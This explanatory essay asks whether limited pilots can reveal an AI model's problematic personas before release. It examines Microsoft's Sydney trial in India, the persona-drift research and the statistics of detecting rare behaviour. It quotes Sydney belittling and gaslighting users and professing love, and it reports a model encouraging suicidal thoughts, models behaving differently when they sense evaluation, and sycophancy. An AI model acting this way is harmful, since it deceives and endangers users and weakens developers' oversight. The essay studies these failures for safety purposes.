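# Whether a limited pilot should be expected to reveal an AI model's problematic personas before wide release

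## What is a limited pilot, and what would it have to reveal?

A limited pilot is a trial in which a restricted group of real people use an AI model before its developer opens it to the general public or to all of a product's users. The group might be a thousand volunteers, people in one country, or the developer's own staff. A pilot of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can show whether the product works and what persona the model has, which is the recognisable pattern of character in its replies. The persona is usually that of a helpful assistant, but some models have at times produced bullying or flattering replies.

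In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot inside its Bing search engine, at first for a limited set of users. Within days people were publishing conversations in which the chatbot turned belligerent or professed its love, and called itself Sydney. As Mollman (2023) reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, Microsoft then confirmed that Sydney was the code name of a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020. According to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*, the chatbot had told a user in India in 2022 that she was "irrelevant and doomed", and the complaint was on a Microsoft forum. The executive in charge said he had known of no such problems.

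Evidence from the forum suggests that the persona appeared during the pilot, but the launch went ahead anyway. Whether that is surprising depends on the type of pilot and the type of persona it had to reveal.

### Kinds of pilot

A regional trial limits a new model or feature to users in certain countries. On 13 November 2025, OpenAI opened group conversations in ChatGPT to users in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. Anyone there with an account on one of four consumer plans could take part, so the participants were ordinary customers. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) gave the aim as learning how people use the chatbot together and how to extend the feature to more places. The trial also involved the model's persona, because OpenAI had trained it in new social habits, such as when to join a conversation and when to keep quiet. A week later, the company called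 the early feedback positive, without describing it, and began extending the feature worldwide.

In an A/B test, the developer gives the new version to a random share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's, usually to find out whether people prefer the new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that once a model has passed its safety checks, the company gives it to a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. These are all aggregate measures, so a developer can run the whole test without anyone reading a conversation.

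People in an opt-in alpha have asked to take part and expect to report back. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran such a pilot for a version of Claude that operates a web browser, with 1,000 subscribers from a waiting list. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* explains that tests inside the company cannot reproduce the range of sites people visit and the things they ask for there. The company wanted examples of unsafe behaviour, and of attacks by malicious websites, that its controlled tests did not contain. It also asked for testers without safety-critical or otherwise sensitive set-ups, blocked financial and adult sites, and advised people to start with sites they trusted. These precautions are sensible, but each makes conditions in the pilot milder than those the product will face after wide release.

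In a vetted preview, the developer chooses the participants, which are usually organisations. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to launch partners including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could secure important software before others had a similar model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a similarly restricted start in June 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s next ChatGPT-5.6 upgrade* reported that OpenAI said the US government had requested the restriction. Much of what a developer learns from such a preview presumably comes from the partners' own reports, and people looking for software vulnerabilities have little reason to confide in the model or argue with it.

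*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned that outside testers might fear losing their early access if they shared unflattering outputs, and proposed that a neutral board choose the testers.

Finally, internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff for real work before any outside release. It is the pilot the developer can watch most closely and stop immediately. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited, monitored staff use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The company saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed, and it paused access. It wanted to learn how the model acted over long tasks, which is a different question from how a chatbot treats a lonely stranger.

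All of these are related to an older practice, staged release. In 2019 OpenAI published its GPT-2 model in four sizes, smallest first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks, and that findings from the smaller models guided decisions about the larger ones. The sequence took nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). But OpenAI restricted which sizes of the model were available, whereas a pilot restricts who may use the model.

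### Tests that are not pilots

Developers also test models without ordinary users. In an offline evaluation, they run a fixed set of prompts through the model and score the replies. In red-teaming, paid or volunteer testers recruited by the developer try to make the model break its rules.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) tested applications with fixed prompts, red-teaming and field testing, in which people use a system in realistic settings. It told red-teamers to make the applications' safeguards fail, and field testers to do things like plan a meal around their own diet. In the example results, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk, a meal-planning application scored 6.30 with fixed prompts, 3.39 with red-teamers and 2.80 with field testers. The order was reversed for an application that answered questions about television series without giving away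 the plot, which scored 2.29, 3.55 and 4.29 respectively. The exercise covered only 508 annotated dialogues, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the results suggest that one kind of test can't replace another.

A pilot is most like field testing, except that pilot users bring their own purposes, while NIST assigned most of the tasks. On NIST's questionnaire, field testers rated whether the application had been helpful, accurate, satisfying and humanlike, and whether they trusted it. The questionnaire did not cover hostility or flattery, and a flattering application might well have scored highly.

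*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) identifies three weaknesses of offline evaluations. The prompts cover too few of the ways people use a model. Evaluators often choose prompts because they are likely to cause trouble, so the failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. And models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which is known as evaluation awareness. A pilot largely avoids these problems because its questions come from real users. But evaluators have less control over what a pilot covers, and it may not include situations they could test deliberately offline, such as a suicidal user or a forty-message argument.

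### Why one model can have several personas

A language model starts with pre-training, where it learns to predict how text continues in a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. To predict this text well, it needs some model of the people who wrote it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the pre-trained model to an author who can voice many characters.

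Post-training then shapes one of those characters, the Assistant. OpenAI says it first trains the model on examples of ideal replies. It then has the model write replies to many prompts, rates them, and adjusts the model to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. The ratings combine several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer, and changing how much each signal counts can change the Assistant's character.

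The developer can also steer the model with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. The prompt can set a tone, forbid a topic or assign a role, so two products built on the same model can behave quite differently.

None of this removes the other characters. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three openly available models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it produces text. The activations varied most along one direction, with Assistant-like roles at one end and fantastical ones at the other. The researchers then tracked where a model sat along that direction during a conversation. Coding and other bounded tasks kept it at the Assistant end. Emotional disclosures and probing questions about the model's own nature moved it away,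 a shift called persona drift. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. The paper concludes that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its intended persona.

The three models are older than those that companies now pilot, so the strength of the tether may differ today. Marks and colleagues also say they are unsure how complete the theory of characters is, and they discuss a rival view in which the model has its own aims and only plays the Assistant. If that view were right, good behaviour in a pilot would be weaker evidence than it looks.

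The most important consideration in designing a pilot is whether a persona appears with most users or only under certain conditions. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 was closer to the general kind. Even a small trial contains many examples of such a persona, and the difficulty is recognizing them as a problem. Sydney's hostility was closer to the conditional kind. Mollman quotes a Microsoft vice-president who blamed very long chats for replies in an unintended tone. Adding users helps reveal a conditional persona only if some of them create the right conditions. A thousand programmers could use a model for months without moving it away from its Assistant persona, and so never see the character that a distraught teenager encounters in one evening.

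### Five conditions

For a pilot to reveal a problematic persona in time, five things have to go right.

1. The behaviour occurs during the pilot. If a persona surfaces only in very long chats and the trial's users ask one-line search questions, nobody will see it.
2. The developer records it. Williams and colleagues, studying ChatGPT traffic, left out temporary chats, employee and enterprise use, and conversations with attached files; a persona confined to those would leave no trace in an analysis built the same way.
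3. Someone recognises it as a fault. The Microsoft representative who answered a forum complaint about Sydney was, Semafor reports, not sure she understood the post.
4. Someone with authority acts on it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off, and the company launched it because users in the trial liked it.
5. The system in the pilot is the one the developer releases. Microsoft described the chatbot it tested in India as a feature based on "earlier models".

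The last condition covers more than the model itself, because a new system prompt or a higher limit on conversation length can also change the persona.

All five conditions must hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the pilot has about a one in three chance (0.8 to the fifth power) of revealing the persona in time. A clean result, meaning a pilot that ends with no recorded instance of the behaviour, could occur because the model is harmless, because the behaviour never came up in the trial, or because it came up but nobody recorded or recognised it.

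### Two senses of "expected"

Saying that a pilot "should be expected" to reveal a persona can be a prediction that, with these users and this much use, the persona will probably come to light. It can also be a judgement that a developer who missed the persona is to blame for failing at something it ought to have done. People arguing about Sydney can easily shift from one meaning to the other.

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told the journalist whose conversation had made Sydney famous that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Scott was describing what lab tests can predict, and their limits are if anything a reason to run pilots. They do not excuse missing what users in India had already reported. Semafor's reporter was judging whether Microsoft was at fault. She forgave executives for overlooking a few forum posts, but thought they should have known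 that chatbots tend to behave badly when users provoke them. Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot in 2016, less than a day after its release, for racist and sexist messages. By her argument, the company had reason to look for a hostile persona whatever its pilot found.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode includes both senses of "expected". The company wrote that "We can’t predict every issue" and also that it was "ultimately our responsibility" to interpret users' feedback correctly. These statements are compatible. Whether a behaviour occurs in a pilot depends partly on luck and on who takes part, so a developer that ran a careful trial and saw no problems may have done nothing wrong. The developer has much more control over whether it records and recognises the behaviour, acts on it, and releases the same system it tested. It can also deserve blame for missing a persona that its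 pilot had almost no chance of showing, if it knew how narrow the pilot was and took the lack of problems as proof that there were none.

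## What did Microsoft's trial of Sydney in India and Indonesia show?

Sydney had been talking to members of the public for at least a year before it became famous. The tests in India began in late 2020. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot "for years"* (2023), citing a report by The Verge, dated the first public tests inside Bing to 2021, in a small number of countries. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, said on Twitter that the markets were "mostly India and Indonesia". Almost nothing about the Indonesian tests has become public, so almost all the evidence comes from India.

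### From regional trial to public preview

Microsoft kept the name Sydney while changing the model behind it. When someone on Twitter asked Parakhin whether the 2023 chatbot was much the same as the one from two years earlier, he answered that "it was all gradual iterations". The first version used Turing-Megatron, a language model Microsoft had built with the chipmaker Nvidia, and the latest used the best model OpenAI had produced by then.

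The switch began earlier than Microsoft at first admitted. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had just left OpenAI, said that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Roose (2024) reported the claim in the New York Times, along with a denial by Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, that the India tests had used any OpenAI models. The syndicated copy in the NZ Herald has only the denial. After the article came out, Shaw reversed himself and said Bing had run "a small flight" (Microsoft's term for giving a new feature to some of its users) that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. So at least some people in India were using a system that drew on OpenAI's new model, and Microsoft's spokesman still did not know this well over a year later.

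On 7 February 2023 Microsoft showed the new Bing to nearly 100 journalists and analysts at its headquarters (Oreskovic, 2023, *4 key takeaways after using Microsoft's OpenAI-powered search*). The company then began letting in people from a waiting list, which was technically another limited pilot, though a far larger one. Bloomberg reported that after a week the testers came from more than 169 countries and that over 70 per cent approved of the product.

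Some users were already having strange arguments with the chatbot. Fortune (2023) described one that began when a user asked what time the new *Avatar* film was showing in Blackpool. The chatbot replied that the film, due on 16 December 2022, was not out yet. The date was 12 February 2023, which the chatbot took to be earlier. It then said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022, and later told the user, "You have not been a good user".

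On the evening of 15 February, Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week. It acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its "designed tone". People were also using the chatbot for "social entertainment", which Microsoft had not fully envisioned. Kevin Roose's account of his conversation appeared the next morning, according to GeekWire. The chatbot had told him that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, and that it loved him and he was not happily married. Microsoft had therefore noticed the trouble with long conversations before the most famous example appeared, but not before other users had posted theirs.

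Within days the company capped conversations at five turns, Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?* reported. A turn is one message from the user and the reply. Parakhin said the daily limit was 50 and asked his followers whether to raise it. Of the 64 who answered, 94 per cent wanted more than the six turns and 60 messages he was offering. When users asked about its feelings or about Sydney, Mollman reported, Bing now said that it preferred not to continue the conversation.

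### The complaint of November 2022

By then people had found the forum thread "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving", which a user in India had started on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The user wrote that the chatbot "became rude" after being compared to a robot named Sofia. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, described the chatbot as obsessed with a fictional battle between this robot and its own creator. When the user warned that they might report it, the chatbot called this "a useless action" and wrote, "No one will listen to you or believe you." The line about being irrelevant and doomed came in the same reply. When the user mentioned sharing screenshots, the chatbot called the user "either delusional or paranoid". It also wrote, "I do not learn or change from your feedback. I am perfect and superior."

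Another user wrote, "I think this bot either needs to be removed or fixed completely," according to Semafor. The customer service representative did not understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing.

Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* summarised another exchange in the thread, dated 5 December, in which a user argued with the chatbot about who owned Twitter. The chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal was still the chief executive, and when the user said that Elon Musk now owned the company, it accused them of spreading disinformation. Musk had bought Twitter in October. In the argument about *Avatar* ten weeks later, the chatbot was similarly wrong about something recent and became hostile when the user disagreed.

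Neither Mollman nor Al-Sibai could authenticate the transcripts. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing but did not comment on the exchange when Mollman asked. The transcripts seem unlikely to be invented, because they were on Microsoft's own site more than two months before the chatbot's manner became notorious, and a hoaxer would have had to guess that manner in advance. Selective quotation is a more realistic worry, since a user can leave out whatever they wrote to provoke the chatbot.

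### What did Microsoft know?

On 19 February 2023 Parakhin wrote on Twitter that the hostile behaviour had been "a genuine surprise". He said Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining" and with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". His team had been concentrating on accuracy, security and "RAI issues" (responsible AI, Microsoft's name for its work on ethics and safety).

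The next day Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping firm Nomic, posted about the forum thread. He was apparently the first to do so, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis.

That order of events makes his original statement easier to believe. If he had known about the thread, he would have been foolish to make a claim that anyone could refute by searching the company's forum. More probably, he was describing the feedback his team had collected and analysed, and the forum posts were not in it. Even so, "zero" was a claim about what users had experienced, and he could vouch only for the feedback that had reached him.

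Bloomberg's account is hard to reconcile with his. It reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive replies dating back to November. If that is right, somebody at the company had understood the complaints and tried to fix the problem, and the executive speaking for the product did not know. However, the article's only evidence is a statement from a spokesperson, who said that earlier tests had informed the company's work and that it continued "to tune our techniques", but did not mention aggressive replies. Bloomberg may have had other sources, but on the published evidence the months of tuning could have been aimed at something else.

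Kokotajlo's account is more damaging. Microsoft says that in 2021 it and OpenAI set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. Kokotajlo told Roose he had heard that Microsoft began the India test without the board's approval. By his account, the safety board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch. Shaw eventually confirmed that the test used an early GPT-4 model and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand, adding that approval came later. His quoted statement does not cover the reports of strange behaviour, so these rest on one former employee's second-hand account. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, adds that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, failed to tell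 OpenAI's board of directors about the unapproved test.

If Kokotajlo is right, news of the chatbot's behaviour reached the body responsible for reviewing the model before release, so the episode involved more than a few unread forum posts.

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI warned Microsoft in early 2023 not to rush. OpenAI's team reportedly pointed to the risk of launching a chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4 without further training, and said it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. The warning seems to have come from knowledge of the model rather than from the trial in India, and "bizarre" doesn't necessarily mean hostile. But it gave Microsoft a reason to watch for odd behaviour, and its trial users' complaints were an obvious place to look.

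### Why the chatbot quarrelled

Parakhin blamed "a tagging issue" in long conversations. At each turn, a chatbot's software gives the model the text of the conversation so far, with labels showing who wrote what, and the model produces the next message. Parakhin said that the model became confused about who had said what and fell back on continuing the pattern: "Someone is arguing, most likely it will continue." A user who wrote rude or strange things for several turns could get the model to predict the user's next message instead of replying. Starting a new conversation solved the problem because it removed the quarrel from the text.

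Parakhin added that most conversations lasted one to three turns, and that the company had only recently discovered the drift in longer ones. This is probably the best defence of the trial, because if hostility took 15 questions to develop and most people asked two, a year of use in India might have produced very few examples. But if the total number of conversations was large enough, there could still have been many long ones. It is also unclear whether his figure describes the regional trial. He may have meant use of Bing's chatbot in general, or the first weeks of the new preview.

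The explanation accounts for why Microsoft introduced the five-turn cap so quickly, because a quarrel has less room to build in a short conversation. It also fits Microsoft's own review, in which the company said that very long sessions could confuse the model. It fits some cases less well. Roose's conversation ended in declarations of love, which a model that simply continues an argument would not produce. The persona drift that Lu and colleagues later measured also needs no argument to set it off. Parakhin called the problem a "vector of attack", but the person asking about cinema times was not attacking anything, and the chatbot introduced the strange statement itself.

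Microsoft had tried to find such faults before the launch. Its president, Brad Smith, said that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied potential harms and built ways of measuring them. Sarah Bird, who led the responsible AI engineering, said at the launch that the company had a new way of using generative tools to identify risks. Parakhin described the method as setting the chatbot up "to break itself", but said the simulated user was less creative than a person and "very nice by default". A polite simulated user is unlikely to start an argument, and may well give way when the chatbot gets the year wrong. Complaints from India would have helped, because they contained the kind of argument the automated tests lacked.

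Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, proposed a different cause. He argued that Sydney, unlike ChatGPT, had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part of post-training that relies on people's ratings of replies. He thought Microsoft had received an early GPT-4 in a hurry, trained it on sample conversations and connected it to a search engine. This would explain why the chatbot was so much less stable than ChatGPT, and why Bird's description of its training did not seem to include that stage. Branwen also cited as support the Wall Street Journal's report that the model needed more training.

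Branwen was right that the model was a version of GPT-4, but his claim that Microsoft skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is still conjecture. On 1 March 2023 Parakhin wrote that Bing's new conversation modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Branwen took this as a sign that Microsoft had only just added RLHF, but Parakhin didn't say when it began. A later New Yorker article stated that the original chatbot had received RLHF. Branwen noted the contradiction and doubted the article because it didn't match how Sydney behaved. His argument is therefore partly circular, since he uses the lack of RLHF to explain Sydney's behaviour and then uses that behaviour to reject evidence that Sydney had received RLHF.

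### Did nobody listen, or was there too little to hear?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, thought the pilot had revealed the persona and Microsoft had ignored it. In *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, he wrote that he had first suspected a hoax, because it seemed incredible that "The Responsible AI Company" had known in November how badly the chatbot could behave and had "powered through". He placed the thread in a timeline that ran from Microsoft's withdrawal of its earlier chatbot Tay, through its Responsible AI Standard of June 2022, to an essay by Brad Smith on responsible AI five days before the launch.

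Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Parakhin both suggested that the company could have learned about the persona only from the public. Scott thought lab tests could never have found it, and was glad that the discussion was happening "out in the open". Parakhin concluded that it was important to work "with real users, not in the lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, told Axios much the same. Mehdi also said the company did not regret its decision, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*.

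All three were comparing the laboratory with the public launch, but the people in India were real users too.

The behaviour almost certainly occurred during the trial, which rules out the strong claim that only wide use could have revealed it. The known complaints came from people who had compared the chatbot to a robot or corrected it about Twitter, which takes no expertise. Branwen objected that trying the chatbot on unsophisticated users was no substitute for exposing it to experts who enjoy breaking such systems, which is true of elaborate attacks.

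Users also recorded the behaviour on a Microsoft website, but Parakhin's concession implies that his team's analysis did not include it. The help desk failed to recognise the problem, and staff further up may have found it hard to recognise too. A team looking for factual errors, security holes and the standard categories of harmful content could read that transcript and find no obvious category for a chatbot that tells its user nobody will believe them.

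The evidence conflicts on whether anyone acted on the complaints. According to Kokotajlo, the safety board knew and let the launch proceed. Bloomberg's report implies that engineers were working on the problem. If so, they either failed to fix it or fixed it in a model that Microsoft then replaced. Either way, the chatbot was still hostile when it reached the preview, despite the complaints.

Microsoft's defence is most persuasive on the last condition, that the system in the pilot should be the one the developer releases. Sydney changed repeatedly and ended up on a model from a different company, so an engineer who read the thread in November might reasonably have expected the next model to behave better. But if complaints about an earlier version were weak evidence about the new Bing, then a year without complaints was equally weak evidence, and Parakhin had no right to be surprised by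 what followed.

Marcus's charge goes a little further than his evidence. A post on a company's forum gives the company the information, but it doesn't show that the people who approve launches knew about it. Kokotajlo's later account suggests that the knowledge got much closer to those people, though he relies on what others told him. Parakhin may also be right that hostile conversations were too rare in the trial to form a visible pattern. The trial produced a few clear warnings, and Microsoft had no reliable way of getting them from an angry user to someone who understood what they meant. Fixing that would have been much easier than making the trial produce more warnings.

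The February 2023 preview further weakens the case for wide release. It was still restricted to invited testers and people from a waiting list, but it exposed the persona within about a week, so Microsoft could cap conversations before opening the chatbot to everyone. The preview had far more users than the "small flight" in India, and some of them were journalists, so its failures were reported in the news and help-desk staff didn't have to interpret them.

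### What the record leaves open

Outsiders can't judge how well the Indian trial revealed the persona, because Microsoft has never published the number of users or conversations. Shaw called the part of the test that used the early GPT-4 "small," but the older versions may have had many more users.

It is also unclear which model the complainants were using. The user who posted on 23 November might have been talking to the early GPT-4, a Microsoft model, or a mixture of both. If it was GPT-4, the trial gave a direct preview of what the public would meet in February, and Microsoft's phrase "earlier models" understates the connection. If it was an older model, two quite different models produced almost the same character under the same name, which would suggest a shared cause, perhaps Microsoft's instructions to the chatbot or the conversations used for training. The complaint would have been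 worth investigating either way, but it would have been a good forecast of how the released model would behave only in the first case.

The public evidence of complaints consists of a handful of posts, mostly in a single thread, and Kokotajlo's unspecified "series of reports". A comment under Marcus's article points to a 2021 forum thread about a Bing chatbot called Sydney, which shows that people had met it by then but not that it was rude to them. Willison notes that the forum has since been taken down, leaving an archived copy of the November thread. Microsoft may hold other complaints that it has not released, and many users who had an unpleasant conversation presumably never reported it. Without a count of hostile conversations, or of all conversations, there is no way to work out how often Sydney was hostile to users in India, or how likely a trial of that size was to reveal the problem.

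## How many conversations does it take to see a rare behaviour?

Suppose a chatbot turns hostile in one conversation out of every 10,000, and that what happens in one conversation has no effect on the next. Each conversation then has a 0.9999 chance of going well. The chance that two in a row go well is 0.9999 times 0.9999, and the chance that n in a row do is 0.9999 to the power n. In every other case the hostility appears at least once. If p is the rate of the behaviour, the chance of at least one instance is therefore

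1 − (1 − p)^n

A pilot of 1,000 conversations has a 9.5 per cent chance of including at least one instance of a behaviour that occurs on average once in 10,000 conversations. Even a developer who read every transcript and recognised every fault would find no instance of it in about nine such pilots out of ten.

If one conversation in 10,000 is hostile, a pilot of 10,000 conversations contains one hostile conversation on average, but some pilots of that size contain two or three, and 37 per cent contain none. The developer needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

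After wide release, a service with a million conversations a day handles 30,000 of them in about 43 minutes. Each day, roughly 100 users encounter the hostile persona. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent at the scale on which people now use these models.

### The rule of three

A developer doesn't know p in advance, so after a clean pilot it has to work out which rates could plausibly have produced no instances. The usual method is to find the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3.00, and for small p, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three.

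After 1,000 clean conversations, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 1 in 333. A rate at that bound would mean about 3,000 hostile conversations a day on a service that handles a million. Raising the confidence level to 99 per cent increases the numerator from 3 to 4.6, which loosens the bound to 1 in 217 from the same data. For this reason, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a commentary on small medical trials, recommends choosing the confidence level to suit the study.

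The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far below it. For example, when a side effect appears only after a medicine goes on sale, drug regulators advise companies to estimate its frequency by applying the rule of three to the size of the earlier trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this method can make a side effect nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is.

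### When the developer relies on complaints

These figures assume that someone checks every conversation. If the developer waits for users to report trouble, the relevant rate is the chance that the behaviour occurs and the user complains. If one affected user in 100 complains, a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 10,000 produces an average of one complaint per million conversations. The developer then needs about 3 million conversations for a 95 per cent chance of at least one complaint. A pilot of 30,000 conversations, which has a 95 per cent chance of containing the behaviour, has a 3 per cent chance of producing a complaint.

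The conclusion depends heavily on the true complaint rate, which is usually unknown. *Missing data as data* uses the example of a city where residents are asked about burglary and nobody reports one. If 99 per cent of residents answered, burglary is probably rare there, but if only 10 per cent did, the lack of reports is much weaker evidence. The drug-safety guidance advises companies not to calculate how common a side effect is from the reports that patients and doctors happen to send in.

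The same problem affects the Indian trial of Sydney. Five complaints would imply about 500 hostile conversations if one offended user in 100 complained, but about 50 if one in ten did. Microsoft would have learned little even from a year without complaints unless it also knew how readily Sydney's users complained. A persona that users enjoy, such as a flatterer, is even harder to detect through complaints. Its complaint rate may be so close to zero that hardly any pilot is large enough.

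### What a clean result should do to belief

Suppose a developer thinks its model is equally likely to have the 1-in-10,000 fault or no such fault. The developer runs 1,000 conversations, checks them all and finds nothing. A faultless model would always produce that result, and a faulty one would produce it 90.5 per cent of the time. The probability of the fault therefore falls from 50 per cent to 0.905 / (0.905 + 1), or 47.5 per cent, so the pilot should barely change the developer's mind.

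Suppose a developer starts with a 50 per cent probability that its model is faulty. If it checks 30,000 conversations and finds no problem, a result a faulty model would produce only 5 per cent of the time, that probability falls to about 5 per cent. If the developer had relied on complaints and received none, the same 30,000 conversations would have lowered it only to 49.2 per cent.

| Conversations in the pilot | Chance that the fault occurs | Belief in the fault if a full check finds nothing | Chance of a complaint | Belief in the fault if nobody complains |
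|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 47.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 26.9% | 1.0% | 49.8% |
| 30,000 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 3.0% | 49.2% |
| 3,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 95.0% | 4.7% |

The result also depends on how likely the developer thought the fault was before the pilot. A developer with good reason to expect trouble, perhaps because its last chatbot went wrong, might start at 90 per cent. After 30,000 conversations with no sign of the fault, it should still put the chance at 31 per cent.

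Treating a faultless model as the only alternative also overstates what a clean pilot shows. If the fault occurs once in a million conversations, 30,000 clean ones are hardly evidence against it, and a service handling a million conversations a day will still produce about one case daily. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the persona does. One rude reply a day is a nuisance, but a reply that encourages a suicidal user is much more serious.

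### Where independence fails

In the formula, each conversation is another chance to see the behaviour. But suppose the hostile persona appears only after turn 15, and the pilot ends every conversation at turn 5. The rate inside the pilot is then zero, and 1 − (1 − 0)^n is zero for every n, so the pilot would not reveal the persona however many conversations the developer ran.

A milder version of the problem arises when long conversations are possible but uncommon. If one conversation in 100 goes past turn 15, and one in 100 of those turns hostile, the overall rate is again 1 in 10,000. The 30,000 conversations that give a 95 per cent chance of detection include only about 300 long ones, and only those can reveal the hostility. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging medical evidence, advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers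 looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. For a chatbot, "how long" should cover the length of the conversations as well as the length of the trial.

A pilot can be less likely to reveal a rare behaviour when the same people use the model repeatedly. Suppose the hostility depends on a style of conversation that one user in 1,000 has, and appears in a tenth of that user's conversations. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000. If 30,000 different people have one conversation each, the chance of seeing the behaviour is 95 per cent, as before. If 300 people have 100 conversations each, it drops to 26 per cent, because a group of 300 probably doesn't include anyone with that style. At 100 conversations each, the pilot would need about 3,000 people to get back to 95 per cent. Anthropic's trial of Claude in a web browser began with 1,000 people. If they had been a random sample of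 users, the chance of including at least one person with this style would have been 63 per cent, however long the trial ran.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, used the same mathematics to predict how many of a set of prompts would succeed at least once in k attempts, where success might mean solving a problem or getting past a model's safeguards. Each prompt has its own success rate, so they applied the formula to each prompt and averaged the results. Averaging the rates first gives the wrong answer. If one of 1,000 prompts works a tenth of the time and the rest never work, 100 attempts at each will succeed on 0.1 per cent of the prompts, but the formula applied to the average rate predicts 1 per cent.

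Their method assumes that attempts are independent and have the same probability of producing the behaviour, and they say it excludes attempts that react to earlier ones. It therefore doesn't cover an argument with a chatbot. Each rude reply makes another more likely, so 20 turns can't be counted as 20 independent chances of hostility.

### Forecasting from near misses

Counting incidents ignores how likely each conversation was to go wrong. Two pilot conversations may both end politely, even though one had a 1 in 50 chance of ending in an insult and the other a 1 in a billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used such differences to predict failures at a scale they had not tested.

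A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single reply to it shows the behaviour in question. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same query can get a harmless reply 999 times and a harmful one the next time. A developer can estimate the probability by generating many replies and counting how many show the behaviour. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, the developer can calculate its probability directly from the model, which takes much less computation.

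Most of the danger after release comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues therefore define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. The highest probability among 1,000 evaluation queries is a rough measure of Q(1,000). The risk from a release that will handle 100,000 queries depends on Q(100,000), which the evaluation is too small to measure.

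To estimate it, they convert each elicitation probability, here written q, into a score:

ψ = −log(−log q)

The logarithms are natural ones. A probability of one in 100 million gives a score of −2.91, one in 10,000 gives −2.22, and one in ten gives −0.83. They use this odd-looking scale because, among the highest scores, the share of queries above a given score tends to fall in a regular way. If S(ψ) is that share, then

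log S(ψ) = aψ + b

This is a straight line, and its slope a is negative because fewer queries reach the higher scores. The line has some theoretical support. The largest values in samples of many kinds of random quantity follow one of three distributions, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail of this shape. But the argument for expecting a Gumbel distribution here is an analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training, so the main evidence for the line is that it often fits.

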